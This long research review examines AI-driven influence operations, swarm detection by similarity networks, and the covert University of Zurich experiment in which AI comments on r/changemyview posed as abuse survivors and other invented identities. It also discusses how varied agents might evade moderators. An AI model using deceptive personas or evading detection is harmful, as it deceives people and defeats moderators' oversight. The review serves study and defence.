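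The operations that OpenAI described on October 8, 2026 involved real audiences but much less automation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operators ran a front organisation, the Social Research Center, and hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that they used ChatGPT to update their bosses and to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

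The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though many fewer people may have read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

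According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. It had put an earlier China-linked campaign in Category 1, which means activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading. But OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled those of the years before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The operations' reach came mostly from a front organisation and fake journalists who got articles into real publications. A similarity network might have caught the batches of comments, but it would probably have missed the articles, which appeared under different names in different outlets.

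### Whether varied agents can escape detection

Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigns to become much more automated than this. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt as they go to the responses they get;
- need little human oversight;
- can operate across several platforms.

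They argue that agents which vary their wording and posting times may appear no more alike in a similarity network than ordinary people do.

Schroeder and colleagues separate what has already happened from what they expect. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and in laboratory studies language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs. They describe the harms that swarms might do to democracy as "conditional claims". Much of what they write about swarms also describes what operators could do, such as directing thousands of personas or running millions of small experiments to see which messages work. The article doesn't report a test in which varied agents evaded detection by a similarity network.

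None of the cases above fits the whole definition. The fox8 accounts followed fixed rules, and people ran the Russian and Iranian operations. The simulated operators had memories and a shared goal, but they weren't varied. Their posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary agents, and the similarity of what they re-shared was 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.11. A moderator could easily have spotted them. But they weren't instructed to avoid detection, so we can't tell from the simulation whether agents that try to hide would succeed.

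The argument is convincing for wording, which a language model can easily vary, but less so for what a campaign promotes. Pacheco and colleagues foresaw that operators would use language models to paraphrase, so they looked for shared sequences of hashtags rather than shared wording, because accounts promoting the same thing have to keep mentioning it. An operator can hide those mentions among unrelated posts, but then needs many more posts for the same effect. A slow effort to change a community's mood, without promoting a particular link, slogan or candidate, would leave much less evidence to find.

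Schroeder and colleagues aim to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, since they don't expect any defence to stop every swarm. They propose that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination, under public audit, and test their detectors on simulated swarms. Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts with a high swarm score. Stronger checks that a person is behind each account would make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts, and could still allow anonymous posting. Platforms could also stop fake engagement from earning money. An "AI Influence Observatory" of universities and other groups could pool evidence.

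They acknowledge problems with each measure. Attackers can imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements and can corrupt the shields with false reports. Many people have no identity documents. They consider agents that post counter-messages perhaps the most dangerous measure, since a government could use them to suppress dissent. A single forum can use the simulation idea with few resources, by adding artificial coordinated accounts to a copy of its own logs and counting how many its detector finds.

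### When real people look coordinated

Genuine campaigns can produce the same patterns as fake ones. In Pacheco and colleagues' study of hashtags, the largest cluster on one day in October 2018 was 404 accounts using Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The messages were coordinated and automated, but the app's users may all have been real people who supported stricter gun laws. Share buttons on news sites cause a similar problem, because everyone who clicks one posts the same text. Pacheco and colleagues say their method can't distinguish authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination or identify its purpose.

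Popularity can look like coordination too. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) studied 11,874 agents on Moltbook over 30 days. They counted an episode of coordination whenever enough agents commented or voted on the same item within a short time, soon after it appeared. By that definition, a post that many agents happened to like would also count as coordination. More than 98% of the episodes lasted less than a day, and posts with an episode had 506% more early engagement than similar posts without one. Part of that difference is built into the definition, because an episode is itself a burst of early engagement. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that coordination isn't necessarily malicious, that their labels are not established fact, and that the comparison doesn't show cause.

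A cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, and the investigation needs evidence of a different kind from the similarity that produced the cluster.

| Evidence | What suggests a hidden operator | Innocent explanation | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | Selfies taken from other people's pages, as on fox8 | Someone who values privacy borrows a picture | Anyone |
| Promoted websites | Registration within days of each other and a shared server, as with the fox8 sites | One company openly runs them all | Anyone |
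| Origin of the campaign | No organiser or public appeal | Members organised in a private chat | Mostly the members themselves |
| Logins | Many accounts on the same device | A family or library shares a computer | The platform |
| AI use | One customer writes for several personas | An agency writes for real clients | The AI company |

Any one of these signs can mislead, but their innocent explanations are mostly unrelated, so several signs together are much stronger evidence. Account age is less useful than it seems, since most accounts in the fox8 botnet were more than seven years old. Moderators can also ask users how they heard about a campaign. A real campaigner can usually explain, although an agent can invent an answer.

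Mistakes about clusters also do more damage than mistakes about individuals. A moderator who misjudged the gun-control campaign could have banned up to 404 people at once. Discounting a cluster's votes while someone investigates does less harm than banning its members, and is easier to reverse.

Outside researchers never had access to login records, and they have lost access to much of the data they could once see. Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that the end of free access to Twitter's data might make it impossible to repeat their study or find similar networks. Researchers can also rarely see how many people a post reached. Even on Moltbook, where posts, comments and votes were public, Mukherjee and colleagues had to estimate exposure by repeatedly recording which posts appeared in the feeds.

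Some of the best evidence about the newest campaigns is in the records of AI companies. OpenAI could read the Iranian operators' drafts, pitches and internal reports, which no forum or newspaper could have done. But OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the articles, so other researchers will find it hard to check how many people read them.

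## Judging whether hidden accounts change what people see and believe

A moderator who finds a network of hidden accounts still doesn't know whether it influenced anyone. Suppose ten hidden accounts on a town forum argue for closing a street to cars, and vote up a comment so that more people read it. Readers might conclude that most of the town wants the street closed, and some might start to want it closed themselves. The accounts would then have changed what people see, what they think others believe, and what they believe themselves. These effects can also happen separately. For example, a shopkeeper who wrongly thinks she is the only opponent may stop posting without changing her mind. Most of the evidence is about what people see, because that is easiest to count, and it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

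### What people see

Platforms usually rank posts partly by the reactions they have already received. Hidden accounts can therefore use a few early votes or shares to bring a post more readers, who add votes and shares of their own.

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) looked for this kind of amplification on Twitter. The study collected 13.6 million tweets from May 2016 to March 2017 that linked to 120 websites that news and fact-checking organisations considered unreliable. Botometer, the classifier discussed earlier, labelled 6% of a random sample of the accounts as bots, and these accounts had posted 31% of the tweets. On average, a likely bot posted about seven times as many of these tweets as an account not labelled a bot. Likely bots were most common among the accounts that shared an article within seconds of its first appearance.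 They also tended to mention users with many followers, and people retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people.

The 6% is only about 55 of the 915 accounts in the sample, and some of those may have been people, given Botometer's false positives, though Shao and colleagues did check that it wasn't simply giving high scores to busy accounts. The timing is also weak evidence that bots caused the spread, because software that watches a website for new articles will be among the first to share all of them, including those that would have spread anyway. Shao and colleagues calculated that disconnecting the small percentage of accounts most likely to be bots would almost eliminate the spread of these links, but this assumes that people who retweeted a bot would not have found the article elsewhere.

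Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, seem to contradict this. They traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, all carrying stories that fact-checkers had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. When they removed the accounts that a bot detector had flagged, false stories still spread farther and faster than true ones, and they got the same result with a second detector. Bots had sped up true and false stories by about the same amount, so the difference in spread came from people, who may have preferred the false stories because they were more novel.

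Both findings can be right. If bots add 1,000 readers for every 10,000 that a story, true or false, would have had anyway, false stories reach more people than they would without bots, but the ratio of their readership to that of true stories stays the same. A moderator who removes bots may therefore reduce the spread of false stories without reducing their advantage over true ones. Shao and colleagues also point out that they covered many articles that nobody had fact-checked, and that Vosoughi and colleagues did not consider bots that reshare links first posted by people.

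The evidence on votes is stronger, because experimenters can assign votes at random. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some comments on a news site similar to Reddit an up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone. MIT News reports that the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. An up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to add another, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. Down-votes had little lasting effect, because they led to more corrective up-votes as well as more down-votes. Up-votes led to further up-votes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or IT. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a later experiment in which random up-votes raised the final ratings of posts by 11%.

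The extra vote might have attracted friendlier voters or made the same people judge the comment more kindly. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little sign of the first and some evidence of the second. The second effect is a change in people's opinion of a comment, and the team did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about its subject.

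An operator with 40 accounts can up-vote a comment 40 times, but we can't estimate the effect by multiplying the 25% by 40. If a moderator has already identified the accounts, they can estimate the effect more directly by using the site's records to recalculate each thread's ranking without those accounts' votes, then counting how many threads would have had a different top comment. This will probably underestimate the effect, because the recalculation still includes votes from people who saw a comment near the top after the accounts had raised it.

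### What people think others believe

Synthetic consensus is an appearance of wide agreement produced by accounts under common control. Schroeder and colleagues describe how agents could create it by planting the same claim in communities that have little contact and then liking each other's posts. Someone who sees the claim in a cycling group and again in a parents' group will reasonably treat the two as separate evidence, even if the accounts behind them amount to only one or two independent sources. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people then adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to the evidence.

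People may also go quiet. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them. Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this in a network of accounts. When the network was highly polarised, bots that made up 2% to 4% of the participants could tip the apparent consensus their way in two out of three cases, depending on their number and position in the network.

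The simulated people speak or stay silent depending on what they hear from the accounts they're connected to, and they can't tell which are bots. The network also starts out close to balanced, when a small push has the most effect. A result like this depends heavily on how much support people need to see before they speak, as a simpler example shows.

Suppose 40 people on the town forum want to close the street, 40 don't, and everyone is commenting. Four hidden agents join those in favour, so opponents now write 40 of the 84 comments, or 47.6%. If every opponent will comment only when at least 48% of comments are on their side, all 40 go quiet and only comments in favour remain, even though fake accounts were only about 5% of commenters.

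Now suppose instead that opponents' requirements are spread evenly between 0% and 50%. Only the most cautious stop at first. Their silence lowers the share a little and a few more stop, but the process soon settles. If *a* is the number of agents and *x* the number of opponents still speaking, it settles where

$$x = 40 \times \frac{x/(x + 40 + a)}{0.5}, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 40 - a$$

If each of the four agents silences one person, 36 of the 40 opponents keep speaking. The same four accounts can also silence all 40, and a moderator rarely knows which case applies. Members who know each other or have seen a poll may not go quiet at all.

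Truong, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, simulated tactics for spreading low-quality content through a real network of followers. Infiltration, meaning getting many ordinary people to follow the hidden accounts, did the most damage. Flooding the network with appealing but worthless posts increased the damage. Targeting influential users did less harm than targeting users more widely, which suggests that the bots Shao and colleagues saw mentioning famous accounts were not using the most effective tactic. The model assumes that each post has a fixed quality and a separate fixed appeal, and that people reshare what appeals to them. It measures the quality of what circulates, so it is closer to evidence of what people see than of what they think others believe. But hidden accounts can't create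 an impression of agreement among people who never see them, so the number of real members who follow or answer a suspicious account is worth recording.

Neither simulation shows how often real people misjudge opinion because of hidden accounts. A forum can check part of this with a short survey that asks members whether they want the street closed and what share of other members they think want it closed. If 45% want it closed but the average guess is 70%, members on average overestimate support for the closure. Hidden accounts could cause that gap, but so could a few vocal real people.

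### Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign

The best-known study of whether hidden accounts change beliefs examined the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts from their feeds. They estimated that the Russian accounts could have reached 32 million Americans.

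Exposure was concentrated in a small group, with 1% of respondents receiving 70% of the Russian posts and 10% receiving 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. More than half of respondents got none in a typical week. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the Russian posts mostly reached people who already leaned towards Donald Trump.

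Eady and colleagues compared respondents' views on eight issues before and near the end of the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in those views, or between exposure and polarisation or voting. They estimated that the posts reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

This is good evidence against a large effect on individual opinions. Eady and colleagues could rule out effects of more than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a shift of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. The study could easily have missed a much smaller effect. It also depends heavily on a few people, since 1% of the sample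 is only 15 respondents. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, and respondents may not have read the posts that appeared in their feeds. They add that the campaign may have had effects on other platforms, or indirect effects through the public reaction to its discovery.

### The University of Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta", written ∆, to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to see how many deltas they would earn. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous summary, describes the procedure:

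1. A model with web search screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three treatments, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the "personalization" treatment, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies. In the "generic" treatment they saw only the post, and in the personalization treatment they also saw the guesses. In the "community aligned" treatment, the writer was a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.
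5. A model judged the candidates in pairs, in a knockout tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes.

A researcher read each comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. That is more human review than most agents get, but the models still chose the arguments and wrote the text.

The team replied to 1,061 posts and discarded those that someone later deleted, which left 478.

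| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Comments by people | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The Reddit experiment offers no good evidence that profiling people helped persuade them, because the ranges for the personalised and generic versions overlap almost completely. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* nevertheless described the personalised version as the most persuasive.

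Many comments claimed made-up identities or experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that spoke "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, with a sample checked by hand. It found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, while only 4% cited formal credentials. Readers reasonably count experience as evidence, so the success rates may reflect false testimony as well as skill at arguing. The team's summary doesn't give separate rates for comments with and without such claims.

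According to the summary, no user ever raised a concern that AI might have written the comments. But Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and Administrata, reposting 404 Media's coverage, attributes the removals to automated spam filters. Nobody has explained why the other 13 weren't removed.

### How much the success rates show

Random assignment makes the three AI treatments comparable with each other, but not with people, who chose which posts to answer and when. The 3% figure averages over every direct reply, including hasty ones and ones that arrived after the poster had lost interest. The AI replies were posted early, each was chosen from 16 candidates, and they went only to posts that suited the models' knowledge.

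The team accounted for some of this by controlling for how quickly replies arrived, and its results held up. It also compared the AI with individual people who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The AI's generic and personalised replies did better than about 99% of these people, and better than 96% to 98% of the experts, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Careless human comments therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, although the experts still chose which posts to answer.

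A fairer test would randomly assign each poster a reply from either a skilled person or an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments that did this in live text conversations instead of on a forum. Participants weren't told which they were talking to, and the AI was more persuasive. This supports the direction of the Zurich result but doesn't confirm the size of the gap on Reddit.

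The deleted posts are a separate problem, because 55% of the sample disappeared after the AI had replied. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining cases would overstate the AI's success. If the three treatments were about equal in size, the 478 surviving cases produced about 70 deltas. Even if every reply to a deleted post had failed, the success rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. Deletions alone can't explain the gap, though they could have greatly exaggerated it. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give a similar 7.7%, but those comments may include follow-up replies.

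A delta also doesn't establish a lasting change of mind. Community members customarily award one for even a partial change of view, and the team did not ask posters weeks later what they thought. Jaidka and Ahmed report that community members questioned whether all the posters were human.

### Consent and the aftermath

The community's rules banned undisclosed AI content. The researchers didn't ask the moderators for permission, and the CMV Mod Team (2025) said in *META* that it would have refused. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

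The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in advance. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the team later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. In the prompt for guessing people's characteristics, the team also falsely told the model that those people had given informed consent.

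The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but said the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On April 26, the moderators told the community. Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

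Critics thought the university had underestimated the harm. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Gilbert, the AskHistorians moderator, asked whether the community could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) added that the accounts had misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated, and that companies use such scandals as a reason to restrict legitimate research.

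The Zurich researchers were right that an offline test can't show how people respond to hidden agents in a real discussion. The moderators found it acceptable for OpenAI to test its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, but nobody in such a test is having a real argument. Still, people can agree to take part in an experiment without knowing whether their partner is an AI, as those in the 2026 conversation experiments did. The moderators had already helped more than a dozen research teams. The Zurich team could at least have asked whether members would accept a study of this kind, with the details withheld until afterwards.

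The moderators asked that the results not be published, so that other researchers would have less reason to run similar studies. But without publication, nobody outside the team can use its full data to examine the deleted posts or build a better human baseline.

### Why one effect was large and the other undetectable

The Russian campaign and the Zurich experiment differ in how much people saw, who those people were and how the accounts approached them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) helps to separate these explanations, although it covers a chatbot rather than forum accounts. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever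 the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| Case | What people saw | Audience | Form of contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian accounts | Four posts a day on average, but none in most weeks for most people | Mostly committed Republicans | Public posts among many others | None detected |
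| Zurich accounts | Usually one long reply | People who had asked for counterarguments | A direct answer to their own post | 9% to 18% awarded a delta |
| Stealth chatbot | At least one mention for 60% of people in eight weeks | Voters paid to use a chatbot | Remarks in conversations about other things | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Open argument with a chatbot | One conversation | Voters paid to use a chatbot | A conversation about the issue | 0.36 standard deviations |

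The stealth effect would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th. The stealth effect is far too small for Eady and colleagues to have ruled out in 2016, so their null result is compatible with a real but tiny influence.

Low exposure explains only a small part of the difference. If the stealth chatbot affected only the 60% who saw a mention, the average effect on them was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The form of contact probably matters more, since a passing remark gives someone much less to respond to than a conversation about their own reasons. Timing may also contribute, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test about social media, an effect of 0.168 had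 fallen to 0.101 three weeks later.

The audience also mattered. People on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments and had a simple way to show when one had changed their minds. The Russian posts mostly reached people who already agreed with the side they favoured. An agent arguing with hobby forum members who hadn't invited a debate would probably be less persuasive than the Zurich accounts.

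Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots pose less of a political danger than survey experiments suggest, because they can't force users to discuss politics. This reasoning applies less well to forums, where a hidden agent can search for threads in which people are already discussing its subject and reply to them directly. A moderator assessing a network of hidden accounts should therefore count its direct replies to real people separately from its other posts.

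Neither the Zurich experiment nor the study of the Russian campaign shows what happens when many agents support each other in the same discussion. The 1,532 Zurich comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed were spread over 1,515 threads, so almost every poster met only one hidden account. The team also counted only deltas, so it did not measure effects on people who read the threads without posting.

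## Measuring how AI participants change conversation between people

Most agents and AI tools answer questions, summarise long threads, check facts or help people word their posts. Even when they aren't trying to persuade anyone, they can change how people talk to each other. For example, someone who gets an instant answer from an agent may never start talking to the member who would have replied an hour later. Researchers have measured these effects on real platforms and in experiments, and their results seem to conflict. In some studies people got more replies because of AI participants, while in others people had fewer exchanges with each other.

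### Scripted bots on Reddit

The study covering the longest period is about scripted bots. In *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities*, Safadi, Lalor and Berente (2024) analysed almost 70 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2019, in communities where bots had become more active. They distinguished "reflexive" bots, which post when something triggers them, from "supervisory" bots, which enforce a community's rules. One reflexive bot, WikiTextBot, summarised linked Wikipedia pages.

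Where reflexive bots were more active, people were less likely to reply to those who had replied to them, and more likely to reply to someone else. In Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection*, Lalor says that people interacted with a wider variety of others, but with more single posts and fewer back-and-forth discussions. Where supervisory bots were more active, conversation centred less on a few well-connected members. Those members had often worked out and enforced the community's norms. Losing them could make a community less dependent on a handful of people, but could leave newcomers with nobody to explain the rules.

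The data are observational, so something else may have caused these changes. A growing community gives each member more strangers to talk to, which could make contact wider and shallower even without bots. A larger community may also attract more bots. The results may not apply to agents, because WikiTextBot never asked anyone a question or continued a conversation.

### Agents in quiet threads

Chakraborty and colleagues tested agents that could do both. In their experiment with 221 students, agents cut the share of participants who received no reply by more than half. The students, who took part for extra credit, discussed Thanksgiving memories over four days. Three threads had no agents, three had generic agents without personas, and three had agents with personas. The researchers told everyone in the consent form that agents might take part, but did not label the agents in the threads.

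The agents replied to between 67% and 71% of participants, but many participants received no reply from another person. With generic agents, the 74 participants wrote an average of 0.35 replies to each other, or 26 in total. At most 26 people could have received one, so at least 48 of the 74, or 65%, received none. The same calculation for persona agents gives at least 50%.

| | No agents | Generic agents | Persona agents |
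|---|---|---|---|
| Received no reply from anyone | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Received no reply from a person | 63% | At least 65% | At least 50% |
| Replies to other participants, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| "Felt heard", on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

With generic agents, the whole improvement came from the agents' own replies. This may still be worthwhile, because participants in those discussions felt more heard. With persona agents, people may have replied to a wider range of participants, but the number of replies between people hardly changed.

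Chakraborty and colleagues also found that people who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and that only agents replied that fast. They concluded that agents keep people in a discussion if they answer before the person leaves. But about the same share of people posted a second time in all three conditions. People still on the page when a quick reply arrived may have been likely to post again anyway.

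Generic agents asked a question in 68% of their comments. Persona agents used words such as "I" and "my" in 94% of theirs and often shared personal experiences, which they must have invented. People replied to 31% of the generic agents' comments but only 24% of the persona agents' comments.

The agents' questions may explain why the students' own comments became more varied when agents took part. One student wrote about the year the family dog ate the Thanksgiving meal. An agent asked whether enough was left to save dinner, and the student replied with the rest of the story. That kind of answer will resemble other people's comments less than another general description of Thanksgiving would. The comparison uses only the first 15 human posts in each of three threads per condition, so one unusual thread could account for much of the difference. An agent's questions might also be less welcome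 in an argument about closing a street than in a conversation about family holidays.

In a larger study, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov examined more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users on the Chinese platform Weibo in January 2024. They concentrated on people's first encounters with CommentRobot, a language-model bot that comments on users' posts. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), posts that received a bot comment got 23% more comments and 11% more likes. The people who joined in often talked to each other instead of to the bot. But the users who wrote the posts didn't become more active on Weibo afterwards.

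CommentRobot didn't choose posts at random. It often favoured less active users, though active users gained more from its comments. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for this and ran a randomised experiment with 348 active Weibo users. Even so, users might respond differently once comments from a bot are no longer a novelty.

### Tools that help people write and read

AI writing tools can change a conversation even when people still decide what to post. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) recruited 680 Americans and put them in groups of five on a discussion site built for the study. Each group discussed cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for up to ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, while each of the others had a private chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas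 for starting a conversation.

People wrote longer comments with every tool, averaging 28.6 words with the chatbot compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. Conversation starters also spread participation more evenly and made comments more likely to get a reply. But readers clicked "dislike" more often with all four tools, and people with the chatbot or the conversation starters found the group's comments less informative and lower in quality. Møller and colleagues conclude that the tools also lowered the quality of later conversation, even among people who weren't using them.

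Suspicion could explain part of this. On average, people in groups without AI thought that 13.8% of the others were using it, compared with 38% to 44% in groups with a tool. Anyone who had a tool could guess that the others had one too, and may have given lower ratings to comments that seemed generic. Yet only 13% to 16% of the comments in those groups shared text with the chatbot's answers, so people rarely copied from it directly. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of worse comments from the effect of suspecting that AI wrote them. It also had only about 25 groups for each tool, and the members were strangers who talked for half an hour.

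Studies of real platforms have the additional problem that people who write with AI differ from people who don't. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that AI-written posts drew many more comments than other posts. When it compared posts by the same author, the estimated difference fell 80%, from 0.953 to 0.190, so most of the original difference came from who was posting. Moderators who want to know whether AI-written posts get more discussion should also compare posts by the same author, although the result could still be biased if people save AI for the posts they care about most.

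AI can also summarise threads. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on simulated social media sites. People who saw an AI summary wrote better comments, and the comments were not systematically more toxic. But people engaged less with the threads, and what they wrote was closer in meaning to the summary. Engagement probably fell because people read the summary instead of the full thread, and they can't reply to comments they haven't read. An argument that the summary leaves out may also get less discussion, even if several members made it.

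### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how busy the conversations were. In a quiet thread, an agent mostly replies to people who would otherwise have had no answer, while in a busy one its reply may replace a person's. Suppose an agent answers every post within a minute, and one in ten people who would have replied no longer does. In threads as quiet as the students', where about 37 of every 100 participants heard from another person, 63 more would get an answer and about four would lose a reply from a person. In a forum where 90 of every 100 would have heard from a person, only ten more would get an answer, and nine would lose a person's reply.

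The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real figure is uncertain. In the student experiment, people wrote 27% fewer replies to each other with generic agents than without agents, but 4% more with persona agents. Both percentages are imprecise because each comes from only three threads.

The studies also cover very different lengths of time, from four days for the students' discussions to 14 years for the Reddit data. Members who enjoy answering questions may stop visiting once an agent always answers first, but this could take months, so a short experiment would miss it. The Reddit data cover enough time to show slow changes, but much besides bots changed on Reddit in those 14 years, which makes the effect of bots harder to isolate.

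Finally, researchers count different things. The share of students without a reply fell by more than half if agents' replies are counted, but with generic agents it didn't fall at all if only people's replies are counted. Safadi and colleagues measured only conversation between people, so they would not have counted a long, useful exchange between a person and an agent as a benefit.

### How alike agents' comments are

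The students' comments became more varied even though agents' comments tend to be alike. When Chakraborty and colleagues had agents continue Reddit threads, the agents' comments were more alike than people's in all four subject areas. The table shows the average similarity across all 105 possible pairs of 15 comments in a thread. A score of 1 means the software rates two comments as having the same meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

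| Subject | People on Reddit | Generic agents | Persona agents | Agents on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.253 | 0.595 | 0.447 | 0.328 |
| Gaming | 0.220 | 0.548 | 0.458 | 0.272 |
| Relationships | 0.245 | 0.560 | 0.521 | 0.334 |
| Entertainment | 0.180 | 0.463 | 0.406 | 0.312 |
| Overall | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

The researchers sorted Reddit users into 17 writing styles and combined each style with two age groups and two genders to make 68 personas. Each persona's instructions included examples of real comments in that style. This worked well for style. Generic agents averaged 79 words per comment, persona agents 36, and people 34. Writing much more like people would make the agents harder to spot. But the personas closed only about a quarter of the gap in similarity, so what the agents said was still less varied than what people said.

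One likely reason is that the same model, GPT-5.2, wrote every comment. Agents on Moltbook run on several models, and their comments were more varied, though still less varied than people's. The comparison is loose because the Moltbook agents were discussing different things. Even in threads about entertainment or relationships, they often turned to AI identity and meaning.

Changing the agents' personas affected what was discussed more than how varied the discussion was. When 80% of the agents in technology threads had female personas, overall similarity stayed about the same, but the agents wrote more about everyday matters such as ease of use and caregiving. The model was guessing what women would raise from a gender label and a writing style, without input from any women, so an operator who wants to bring in missing perspectives could mistake this shift for success.

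A high similarity score shows that a thread keeps returning to the same few points, but not that everyone agrees. "Close the street" and "don't close the street" are about the same thing, and software of this kind often rates such pairs as similar. The score therefore can't replace the error correlation used to calculate the effective number of voices.

People notice this repetition when agents surround them. For *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) asked 20 people to use Social.AI for a week and keep a diary. On this app, AI agents write every reply to a user's post, and users can choose types of follower, such as supporters or pessimists. In their diaries, participants mentioned repetitive or uniform replies 80 times and shallow emotional connection 41 times, compared with 24 mentions of feeling supported and 17 of feeling popular. One participant chose different types of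 agent to get more variety but still got similar replies. Others stopped trying to read every reply.

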